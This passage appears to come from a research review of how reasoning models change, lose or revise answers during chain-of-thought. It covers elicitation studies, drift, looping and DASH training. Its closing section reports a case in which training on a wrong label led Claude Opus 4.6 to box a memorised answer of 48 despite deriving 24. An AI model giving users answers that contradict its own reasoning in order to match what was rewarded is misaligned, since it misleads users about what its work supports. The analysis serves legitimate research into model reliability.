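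These results support a limited form of the repair explanation. Something like an internal judgement that the answer is wrong seems to cause retraction, but that judgement is often mistaken. When steered towards disbelief, the models withdrew correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the same mechanism could either repair an error or discard a correct answer.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which they note retract frequently, so their low rates don't apply to models such as DeepSeek-R1.

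### Whether inserted errors are easier to notice

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made the error. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model then reached the correct answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

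If a model corrected the user's error 80% of the time and its own error 28% of the time, its blind spot would be 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to without that prompt.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this largely to training data, since ordinary training examples rarely contain corrections, while those from reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. When reasoning models fail to correct an error, then, the reason doesn't seem to be that the error is in their own text.

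But the models had not made most of the errors attributed to them. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these. This sample is hard because it excludes every error that a model had already corrected.

Phan and colleagues found a similar gap in reasoning models. Without inserted errors, a wrong trace led to a right final answer on at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems. This figure understates how often the models recovered from wrong traces, because most traces were correct. For R1-32B, 5.5% of traces were wrong, and about one in eleven of those (0.5% of all traces) led to a right answer. With inserted errors, R1-32B went from a wrong trace to a right answer on 74% of all problems.

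Inserted errors may be easier to notice because they are crude, like 3 + 4 = 6, or because they are unlike anything the model would have written. Doubt also followed correct steps from another model, which suggests that unfamiliar text alone can prompt a check. The problems also differ in difficulty. R1-32B can solve most GSM8K problems, so after an inserted error it usually only has to solve the problem as it would have anyway. Its own wrong traces come mainly from problems that are hard for it, where a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first.

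A fairer comparison would use problems that a model usually solves but sometimes gets wrong. An experimenter could cut off a failed attempt just after its first mistake, sample many continuations, then do the same with a different mistake inserted at that point. If the model recovered equally often, the high recovery rates for inserted errors would be a reasonable guide to how often it recovers from its own errors on problems within its ability. If it recovered less often from its own mistake, the inserted one must have been easier to notice or fix.

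## The view that most changes are brief fluctuations around a settled answer

According to the fluctuation explanation, a model usually settles on an answer early, and most later changes are departures that it soon undoes. If so, most switches should disappear when an analyst ignores very short departures, and the model should rarely change an answer it has written down. Both predictions are fairly accurate. Whether the model settles early depends much more on the task than these two results do.

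### How often elicited answers change

Datta and colleagues used forced answer completion on four kinds of task: 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 mathematics problems with numerical answers, 1,000 questions that required a search query, and 1,000 requests that required choosing one tool from a list. The table shows their results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, and for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. A brief flip is a departure that the model undoes within three sentences.

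| Task | Model | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Switches after smoothing | Brief flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 3.40 |
| Numerical | GPT-OSS-20B | 9.9% | 13.02 | 2.35 | 5.82 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Multiple choice | GPT-OSS-20B | 56.1% | 2.16 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Search query | Qwen3-4B | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
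| Search query | GPT-OSS-20B | 74.7% | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Tool selection | Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tool selection | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Smoothing removed 77% of Qwen3-4B's switches on numerical problems and 83% on multiple-choice questions, so most of the changes were short-lived. Most were also short-lived in the larger Qwen3 models, which have 8 to 30 billion parameters, and the number of switches showed no consistent trend with model size.

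The averages combine traces with no switches and traces with many. Since 58.6% of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice traces had no switches, the others must have averaged 8.7. The same calculation for numerical problems gives 8.9. For this model, then, the two tasks differ mainly in the share of traces that have any switches.

Traces that still had a switch after smoothing averaged about two switches. On numerical problems, one of these may often be the move from an initial guess to a calculated answer. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 60 points on numerical problems but by only 15 points on multiple-choice questions, so the numerical answers should not be described as settled from the start.

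The search results need some caution because the model generated each query partly at random, so two elicited queries could differ even if the reasoning between them had no effect. The multiple-choice and numerical results don't have this problem because they used the most probable option or token.

Datta and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks. Smoothing reduced the average number of switches per trace from 10.8 to 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from 10.9 to 1.5 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 14.3 to 2.1 on the 2026 AIME. Only 5.2% of final answers on Humanity's Last Exam were correct, so a settled answer there was usually wrong.

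They report that, after smoothing, 32–67% of the reasoning tokens on these benchmarks came after the final switch. Without smoothing, the range is 16–50%, with the lowest figure for AIME, where the answer last changed near the end of the trace. The AIME result may also rest on only 11 problems, since the reported accuracy of 72.7% and no-switch rate of 27.2% are about 8/11 and 3/11.

### The claim that answers change in only 32% of queries

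The abstract of the paper says that Qwen3-4B's answers changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over all the datasets. The unsmoothed rates for the four tasks are very different:

- **Tool selection:** 2.3%
- **Multiple choice:** 41.4%
- **Search query:** 46.5%
- **Numerical:** 80.6%

If every query counts equally, these rates average 37%. The smoothed rates average 31%, closer to the published 32%, so the published figure probably leaves out traces whose only changes were brief. The choice of tasks affects the average even more. Without tool selection, the unsmoothed average rises to 51%, and with only mathematics problems, answers would have changed in four queries out of five.

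The abstract's other main figure, an average of 760 tokens after the final switch, has similar problems. The mean of the four smoothed averages is 756, while that of the unsmoothed averages is 549. These averages apparently cover only traces that contain a switch. For tool selection, that would be about 12 of 1,000 traces after smoothing, yet they would get a quarter of the weight in the overall figure.

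### How much reasoning comes after the answer settles

Min and colleagues counted 41–52% of tokens after the first match with the final answer. This also supports the view, although the figure is an upper estimate. Most of their five models had reached the first match on half of the questions by 40–60% of the way through.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment at which an answer settles. They elicited an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. They then defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

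$$i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} \, (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so the evidence is the shape of the curve rather than the existence of a boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed high and other answers almost disappeared. On average, the boundary was nearer the middle of the trace than the end, but it varied greatly between models. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

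Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning, and kept only those in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence. Even in these traces, where the reasoning was needed, a large part of it came after the answer had apparently settled.

They then tested whether the text after the boundary still affected the answer by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

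The two conditions aren't fully comparable. In the first, the experimenters cut the trace off at the boundary, so the model had only damaged text. In the second, the model had the whole trace, including an undamaged first part that was enough to produce the answer. The later text also had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

### Whether reflection changes the first stated answer

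All of these measurements depend on interrupting the model. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, instead studied only the answers that models wrote without interruption. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model then listed every candidate answer in each trace. Human annotators checked 426 of these candidates and judged 94% correctly extracted.

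Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, or with another correct one. Changes from a wrong answer to a correct one mostly made up less than 2%. The table compares the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer for three of the models:

| Model | MATH-500, first → final | AIME 2025, first → final | Average of five sets, first → final |
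|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 81.2% → 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.9% → 93.9% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 79.3% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 89.1% → 90.6% |

Across all eight models, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4–3.5 points of accuracy. This is strong evidence that models rarely change an answer once they have written it.

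Rare changes can still matter. Most first answers were correct, so few needed correcting. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on 7.8% of problems and its final answer on 2.6%, a net reduction of two thirds. Part of that gain may be false, because extracting an intermediate result as an answer can register a correction that never happened. About 6% of candidates were wrongly extracted, so such errors could account for much of the 5-point difference.

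A separate test suggests that the gain is at least partly real. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, with the largest loss, 5.8 points, on AIME 2025.

If reflection changes so little, it is puzzling that training produces so much of it. Kang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, two models' first answers had improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection had grown by only 0.3 and 0.1. When they trained ordinary models on traces with different amounts of reflection, traces with more reflection gave better results, again mainly through better first answers. This may be because such traces show several ways to solve the same problem.

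The first candidate usually came after more than half of the reasoning, so a stable first candidate doesn't mean that the model decided early. This timing also helps to explain how elicited answers can switch seven times on a mathematics problem when stated answers hardly change. Many of the switches probably happen before the model first states an answer.

### Answers that can be read before the reasoning begins

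An extreme form of early settling would be an answer that exists before the model has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports a search for such answers in five small models without reasoning training. The questions had two options, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The experimenters took the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning, averaged it separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference as a probe:

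$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicted "yes" more strongly the more closely a new hidden state pointed in the direction of $w$. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for every model on two of the tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the model had the most left to work out. Its AUROC there was only 0.69 to 0.88, and reasoning helped more than on any other task, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

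Steering along $w$ often flipped the answer, and more often than steering in random directions. In one example, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its new answer. The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may partly have changed the answer directly. In the one reasoning model tested, the probe had some success but steering had little.

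An answer that a probe can detect early may still change. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect, replacing the model's reasoning with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. The early answer therefore seems to be a strong but reversible starting point.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar in reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A probe could read the decision before the model acted, and in some cases before its first reasoning token. Steering flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. This fits the tool-selection results of Datta and colleagues, who found almost no switches, although choosing between tools is a different decision from choosing whether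 to use one.

Much of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones might behave differently. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe could read the answer earlier in larger models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. In 215 of 522 traces from the full-sized model, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one of these traces, on the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

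Model size therefore doesn't seem to weaken the case for early settling on recall questions. On GPQA-Diamond, though, the same large model's answer became readable only gradually. A question's difficulty for the model may matter more than the number of parameters. It is also unclear how far this applies to long tasks with tools, which may have no single final answer to track.

### An answer may look settled only in hindsight

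Scalena and colleagues found that confidence stayed high after the boundary, while Min and colleagues found that models often changed answers that looked stable. Even Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the most accurate of their five models, did this. When the rule of three identical answers would have stopped it on a wrong answer, it later reached the correct one 66% of the time.

The two findings are compatible because the experimenters had different amounts of each trace to work with. Scalena and colleagues located the boundary using the whole trace, so they knew which answer was final. A stopping rule has only the text so far, and a confident temporary answer can look just like a final one. When Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the boundary during the reasoning, it fired too early in up to about a fifth of traces on some benchmarks.

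Later checking can therefore be worthwhile even if it usually changes nothing, because the model can't identify in advance which answers will fail. Scalena and colleagues also warn against treating the later text as useless, since it might help with follow-up questions or have served a purpose during training.

Another result suggests that answers can settle late even when related information is present early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes models doing arithmetic with carried digits. Probes could detect information about the carries at the prompt, during the reasoning and at the answer. But the elicited answer changed substantially along the way and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

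### What a brief flip means

A brief flip can have at least three causes, although the word "fluctuation" suggests noise around a fixed answer. The model may be close to a tie, so a small change in the text makes a different answer the most likely one. It may be evaluating another answer as a real alternative. Or it may be partway through a calculation, in which case the experimenter gets an intermediate result.

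The pencil problem shows how an intermediate result can cause a flip. Suppose a model would answer 69 if interrupted, and then writes that 7 × 12 = 84. An experimenter who interrupts it there might get 84, and then 69 again one sentence later. This would count as a flip even though the model never treated 84 as the answer to the question. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* suggests a similar explanation for its results, that reasoning temporarily favours partial results until later work restores the correct answer, but its measurements can't confirm this.

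Some temporary answers are clearly more than noise. Scalena and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's different traces for the same MATH-500 problem. The median overlap between their sets of confident temporary answers was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Random wavering would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answers so consistently. Traces with such answers were also more than twice as long as those without. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered in writing more often when it was less certain, which also suggests that some wavering reflects real uncertainty.

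A brief flip need not be a departure from the model's final answer, and Datta and colleagues don't report how many were. Smoothing moved the last switch earlier in most of their tests, so at least some of the brief flips must have happened after the model first reached its final answer.

Their data could help separate the causes, because for multiple-choice questions they recorded a score for every option at every step. If most flips are near-ties, the leading option should be only slightly ahead of the runner-up before, during and after the flip. A large lead for the temporary answer would point to a real change of answer, however brief. For numerical problems, an analyst could check whether the temporary answer matches a number the model has just calculated.

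## The view that further reasoning loses correct answers

A model sometimes abandons an answer and never returns to it. For example, it may work out that a train arrives at 11:05, recheck its work and finish on 10:55. The loss explanation holds that in such cases the extra reasoning led the model away from a correct answer.

Lee and colleagues call this answer drift. Suppose that a trace states the answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_K$ in that order and that the correct answer is $a^*$. The trace drifts if

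$$\hat{a}_K \neq a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_i = a^* \text{ for some } i < K$$

In the pencil problem, the sequence 69, 59 is drift, and so is 59, 69, 59. The sequence 69, 59, 69 isn't, because it ends on the correct answer. Whether a change counts as drift depends entirely on the answer key. If the school had given away 25 pencils instead of 15, the move from 69 to 59 would have been a correction.

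### How often models lose a correct answer

Lee and colleagues give no overall drift rate. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured something similar. They elicited an answer after every step and counted the questions on which at least one of these answers was correct but the final answer was wrong. On GPQA, where each question has four options, this happened on 22.1% of questions for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1, another open model. Qwen3 got 44.2% of the questions wrong, so in half of its wrong traces an earlier elicited answer was correct.

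Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random at five points in a trace on a four-option question has a 76% chance of choosing the right option at least once ($1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$), and Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions. In their tests of models that reason about images, models finished with a wrong answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had solved at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. The argument is reasonable, but the two formats came from different mixes of benchmarks, so the free-form questions may have been harder. Both language models also lost a correct answer on 33.3% of AIME 2025 problems, but the reported percentages would fit samples as small as 12 and 18 problems.

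Lucky guesses matter less if the model has to write out a complete solution. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for complete solutions in Qwen3-8B's traces on three kinds of task: logic puzzles, planning problems and the 24 Game, in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. A language model translated each step into a standard form, and a program used the translated steps to track what the trace had established so far. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained a correct solution.

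Failed traces often kept searching or checking after reaching a correct solution, but most traces that did this still ended correctly. Their odds of ending on a wrong answer were 0.08 times those of other traces of the same length on the same task, partly because a model that has found a solution has already done the hard part.

### What happens when a model loses the answer

Models often give a reason for abandoning a correct answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran two 32B models on 60 AIME problems with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. They read 80 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B was correct with a smaller budget but wrong with a larger one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and made a mistake, and the other 10 showed a general breakdown of the text. In one counting problem,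 the model reached the correct answer, 220, then wrote that it might have counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198.

A change like this is a revision under the decision procedure above, even though it made the answer worse. The experiment may have made such changes more likely, because the experimenters added "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop before its budget ran out.

Models often lose correct answers through mistakes other than arithmetic. Caldarella and colleagues had a language model classify 4,842 cases in which models that reason about images lost a correct answer. Misread images and faulty logic were the most common errors, and calculation errors never ranked first for any combination of model and benchmark. In one case, a model correctly counted 6 missing bricks, then misread one side of the picture and changed its answer to 5.

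Lee and colleagues looked for signs of error in the text of 960 traces by Nemotron-4B, a small open model, which they sorted into five groups by length. In the shortest group, wrong traces recomputed known quantities 14.6 times per 100 words, compared with 4.9 times for correct ones. In the next-shortest group, the rates were 9.9 and 5.2. Hesitation words such as "wait" were about equally common in wrong and correct traces.

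These figures compare wrong traces with correct ones, so they don't show how traces that drift differ from other wrong traces. Problem difficulty could also explain some of the gap. The wrong traces presumably came more often from hard problems, and a stuck model may keep trying the same numbers without ever having reached the right answer.

### DASH: training a model to keep a correct answer

Lee and colleagues developed DASH (Drift-Aware advantage SHaping) so that a trace that drifts keeps some credit for the reasoning that found the correct answer, which standard GRPO penalizes. DASH works as follows:

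1. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem. A program extracts the stated answers from each trace and compares them with the label.
2. The program divides each trace into segments at the stated answers.
3. A trace that drifts gets a slightly higher reward than other wrong traces. The bonus shrinks as the part after the drift gets longer:

$$r_{\text{drift}} = r_{\text{incorrect}} + \delta \left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{post-drift}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

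4. GRPO turns the rewards into one advantage per attempt, $A$.
5. A segment that ends on a correct answer gets $+|A|$, with less credit for each further confirmation of the same answer. A segment that ends on a wrong answer gets $-|A|$, and the penalty grows to as much as three times that size towards the end of the segment.
6. The text before the first stated answer gets a weak positive signal if the trace later drifts, and no signal if the trace never reaches the correct answer.

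Suppose that a trace finds 11:05, confirms it, and then miscounts and ends on 10:55. If $|A|$ is 0.6, the two methods assign roughly these values:

| Part of the trace | GRPO | GRPO with DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning up to the first 11:05 | −0.6 | +0.06 |
| Check that confirms 11:05 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Miscount that leads to 10:55 | −0.6 | −0.6, growing to −1.8 |

Oddly, the check gets more credit than the reasoning that found the answer, because DASH handles everything before the first stated answer separately.

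Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B with and without DASH. The best average came from combining it with DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias related to length. In this combination they switched off the growing penalty. The table shows accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
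| None of these | 60.5% | 46.1% | 60.9% | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| DR-GRPO | 62.2% | 50.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 65.3% | 47.5% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 59.5% |

DASH raised accuracy on three benchmarks but lowered it by 2.8 points on AIME 2025. The drop is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' statement that drift was most common on AIME 2025, and with their conclusion, which credits DASH with the best result there. With plain GRPO, DASH raised average accuracy by only 0.5 points for Nemotron-4B, but by 1.5 and 4.1 points for two larger models.

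Part of the improvement over DR-GRPO may come from rewarding partly successful attempts. When Lee and colleagues removed the bonus for drifting traces from the GRPO version, average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, the largest drop from removing any single component. The improvement didn't come from shorter responses, since the average length hardly changed. It might not come from less drift either, as Lee and colleagues report how often models recovered from wrong answers after training, but not how often the models drifted.

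### Disregarding a correct solution

A model can also disregard a correct solution that it didn't find itself. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tested this on AIME 2024 problems with three open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace at the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", inserted the full correct solution after each part as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

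The models often wrote much more text, expressed doubt about the solution or discarded it, when they could have adopted it and stopped. On one hard problem, none of them confidently reached the answer, 315, even with the solution in their context. One accepted it only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, writing that "the initial calculation of 315 might be correct".

Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues don't report how often the models ended up rejecting the solution, and much of the extra text may have been harmless checking. The inserted solution may also have differed noticeably from the model's own writing, and von Recum and colleagues found that even correct steps from another model can prompt doubt. The result seems to conflict with Garcia's finding that models tend to copy the last answer in the text. But Garcia made the models answer at once, whereas these models could reason further about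 the solution inserted into their output.

### Suspecting that a question has no answer

Sometimes the correct response is to say that a question can't be answered. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary fact from 582 school mathematics problems and tested whether models noticed. They also wrote questions such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" without giving values for a and b. They used a language model to check each step of the tested models' reasoning for doubts that the question was solvable.

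DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubts in 95.5% of its responses to the altered school problems, on average at about the second step. But it declined to answer or asked for the missing fact in only 16.5% of them. It averaged 3,246 tokens per response, compared with 1,226 for the original problems. When asked only for the value of the variable *a*, it reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

This resembles drift, because the model has the right idea early and ends with a wrong response. But a single doubtful step was enough to count as suspicion, so the model may have doubted that the problem was solvable without ever concluding that it was unsolvable.

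A plausible explanation is that a model never earns a reward for declining to answer if every training problem has a label and the reward depends on matching it. Fan and colleagues instead suspect that training puts too little pressure on models to be brief. They also found that an ordinary 7B model picked up the habit after being trained on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. It then wrote longer responses to the school problems and declined to answer less often.

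Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1 declined to answer 55.7% of the altered school problems, while GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, declined 46.9%. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

### Why looping is a different failure

A model can also fail by repeating itself until it runs out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appears at least 20 times. In one example, the problem involved sorting pairs of letters into two-letter words, and the model endlessly repeated that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order.

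Drift requires at least two different answers, but a looping trace may state none. Looping also depends heavily on sampling temperature. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in about 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its teacher, the larger QwQ-32B, hardly looped at all. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping.

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms and demonstrate them in small models trained to find paths through a graph. One arises when the useful next step is hard to learn. Suppose the training traces take the useful step 60% of the time and restate a known fact the other 40%. A small model that can't tell the useful step from nine similar ones might give each of the ten a probability of 6%. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 40%, so at temperature 0 the model restates it every time. A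 higher temperature lets the model take other steps, but it still rarely picks the useful one, which helps explain why its traces stay long.

The other mechanism can occur without a hard step: if several steps are equally good, small errors in training can make the model slightly favour one of them. The model then tends to favour that step again in similar situations, and a low temperature turns this slight preference into a loop.

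Some traces fit neither category well. Lee and colleagues illustrate drift with two problems on which the untrained model repeatedly found the correct answer, kept checking it, and reached the token limit without giving a final answer. Both attempts failed, but neither counts as drift under the paper's own definition, because the last answer the model stated was still correct.

### The objection that drift counts only failures

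Drift includes only traces that end in a wrong answer, and identifying it requires the answer key. It leaves out all cases where further reasoning corrected a wrong answer, so even a high drift rate doesn't show that models should stop earlier.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, avoided selecting traces by how they ended. They elicited answers from a 1.5B model every 512 tokens on MATH-500 and found 379 traces with a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They then generated four new continuations from the first correct answer in each trace. If further reasoning often made the model abandon correct answers, many of these continuations should have ended with wrong answers.

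When reasoning was continued four times from each of 379 points where the model had the correct answer, only 3.6% of the continuations lost it. At 348 of the points, all four kept it. Where the original trace had ended wrong, 47.9% of the new continuations ended correctly, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. In a separate set of 2,936 traces, ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of the losses. Drift, the loss of a correct answer through further reasoning, therefore seems to be a real but uncommon failure that occurs mainly on particular problems.

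The loss rate is far below the 20–22% that Caldarella and colleagues found on GPQA. Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because the 1.5B model lost a correct answer on only 3.8% of OlympiadBench problems, although it solved fewer than half of them. Lucky guesses are much easier on multiple-choice questions, and eliciting an answer after every step gives the model more chances to make one.

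An elicited answer can change from correct to wrong even when the model would still finish with the correct answer. At 90 points with a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence saying that an error had been found and giving a wrong answer. When made to answer at once, the model repeated the wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When allowed to continue, it finished with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Counting every wrong elicited answer as a loss would therefore make the model look much less stable than it was.

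Zhou, Rong and Lin also question the common use of lower accuracy among longer traces as evidence that further reasoning is harmful. If three of four unfinished traces currently have the correct answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In the 1.5B model's traces, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The removal of finished traces from the group lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while the traces that continued improved by 8.5 points.

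This criticism applies to one of the checks by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, which found that naturally longer traces were less accurate, but not to their main experiment, which made the model use the full token budget on every problem. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000. With 60 problems, that drop amounts to less than one problem, so it is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy overall.

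Even stopping every trace at its best point would have gained little in the tests by Zhou, Rong and Lin. A rule that used the answer key to do this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the 1.5B model (two traces out of 110) and 2.5 points for a 7B model (two out of 80). With so few traces affected, these estimates are imprecise. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters and were tested only on mathematics, which leaves open whether larger models lose correct answers as rarely on other kinds of question.

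## The view that a competing answer overrides the reasoning

A model can give a wrong final answer even though its reasoning still supports the correct one. When a model abandons a correct answer through further reasoning, the trace usually contains a step that leads to the new answer. In an override, the new answer comes from outside the reasoning and replaces the answer the reasoning reached, without refuting it.

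If a competing answer overrides the reasoning, the text should contain reasons for the answer the model abandons but none for the one it ends on. There should also be signs of a competing answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning. The best-documented case meets both conditions, though it is a single transcript.

### The triangle with an area of 24

In the geometry problem in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to find the area of a triangle. Near the end, it had to solve −½S = −12, where S apparently stands for the area. The solution is 24, but the model wrote 48. It then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, and announced a final answer of 48. It wrote that it kept writing 48 "by accident", gave 48 again, and attributed the error first to a demon and then to its "fingers". In its final response to the user, the model derived 24 but put 48 in the box in the next sentence.

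Anthropic had also seen this answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.5. It found a number of cases during the training of Opus 4.6 but none in ordinary pilot use.

The decision procedure for answer changes gives the following labels for the published extracts:

| What the model writes | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the equation and gets 48 | 48 | first answer |
| Questions the 48, recalculates and gets 24 | 24 | revision |
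| Announces 48 as the final answer | 48 | reversion, with 24 not withdrawn |
| Writes that the 48 was an accident | none | retraction of 48 |
| Complains about writing 48, then gives 48 | 48 | repeat of the retracted answer |
| Gives 48, writes "NO", gives 24 | 48, 24 | retraction of 48 and reversion to 24 |
| Complains about typing 48, gives 24 | 24 | retraction of 48, with 24 repeated |
| Blames a demon and accepts 48 | 48 | retraction of 24 and reversion to 48 |
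| Chooses 48, writes "Just kidding", gives 24, then 48 | 48, 24, 48 | two reversions, the second without a retraction |
| Announces that it will type 48 | 48 | no change |
| Derives 24 for the user, then boxes 48 | 24, 48 | two reversions, the first also a revision, ending in self-contradiction |

Without immediate repeats, the answers are 48, 24, 48, 24, 48, 24, 48, 24, 48. That makes eight changes, seven of them reversions. Anthropic left out several passages, so the full response may contain more.

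A calculation supports only two of the eight changes, both from 48 to 24. In each, the model multiplies −12 by −2. No change back to 48 comes with a mathematical reason, although the output refers to a demon. This differs from ordinary drift, in which the model usually generates an argument for abandoning the correct answer.

### How a wrong label could produce the 48

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems whose training label was wrong, as in this problem, where training had rewarded the answer 48 more than 24.

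The GRPO formula shows how strong such a signal can be. Anthropic doesn't specify which algorithm it used, but suppose it was similar. If 15 of 16 attempts ended on 24 and got a reward of 0, and one ended on 48 and got a reward of 1, the mean reward would be 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24. The attempt that ended on 48 would get an advantage of about +3.9, and each correct attempt about −0.26.

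If the model had worked out 24 and then written 48 in the rewarded attempt, that advantage would have reinforced both the correct calculation and the unsupported answer, so training would have done little to remove the contradiction between them. Because no valid derivation leads to 48, the model would have earned the reward more reliably by memorising the answer than by solving the problem.

Anthropic used two tools to look for a memorised answer. One was an attribution graph, which breaks a model's computation into features, or patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and estimates how much each one contributed to a given output. Anthropic traced the "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem statement.

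The other tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations. When applied to a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

The timing is the most useful part of this evidence. A feature promotes 48 before the reasoning begins, so its activity can't come from a later slip or from copying a 48 that the model has yet to write. The transcript alone would also fit a simple slip, because 48 is twice 24 and the model might have mishandled the ½ in the equation.

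The evidence still has gaps. An attribution graph only approximates what the model computes, and an activation oracle can give a plausible but wrong description. Anthropic doesn't report switching off the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24. Another useful test would be to change the numbers in the problem so that the correct area is 30. A model that recognised the problem and recalled its answer would still tend to write 48, while a model that mishandled the ½ would write 60.

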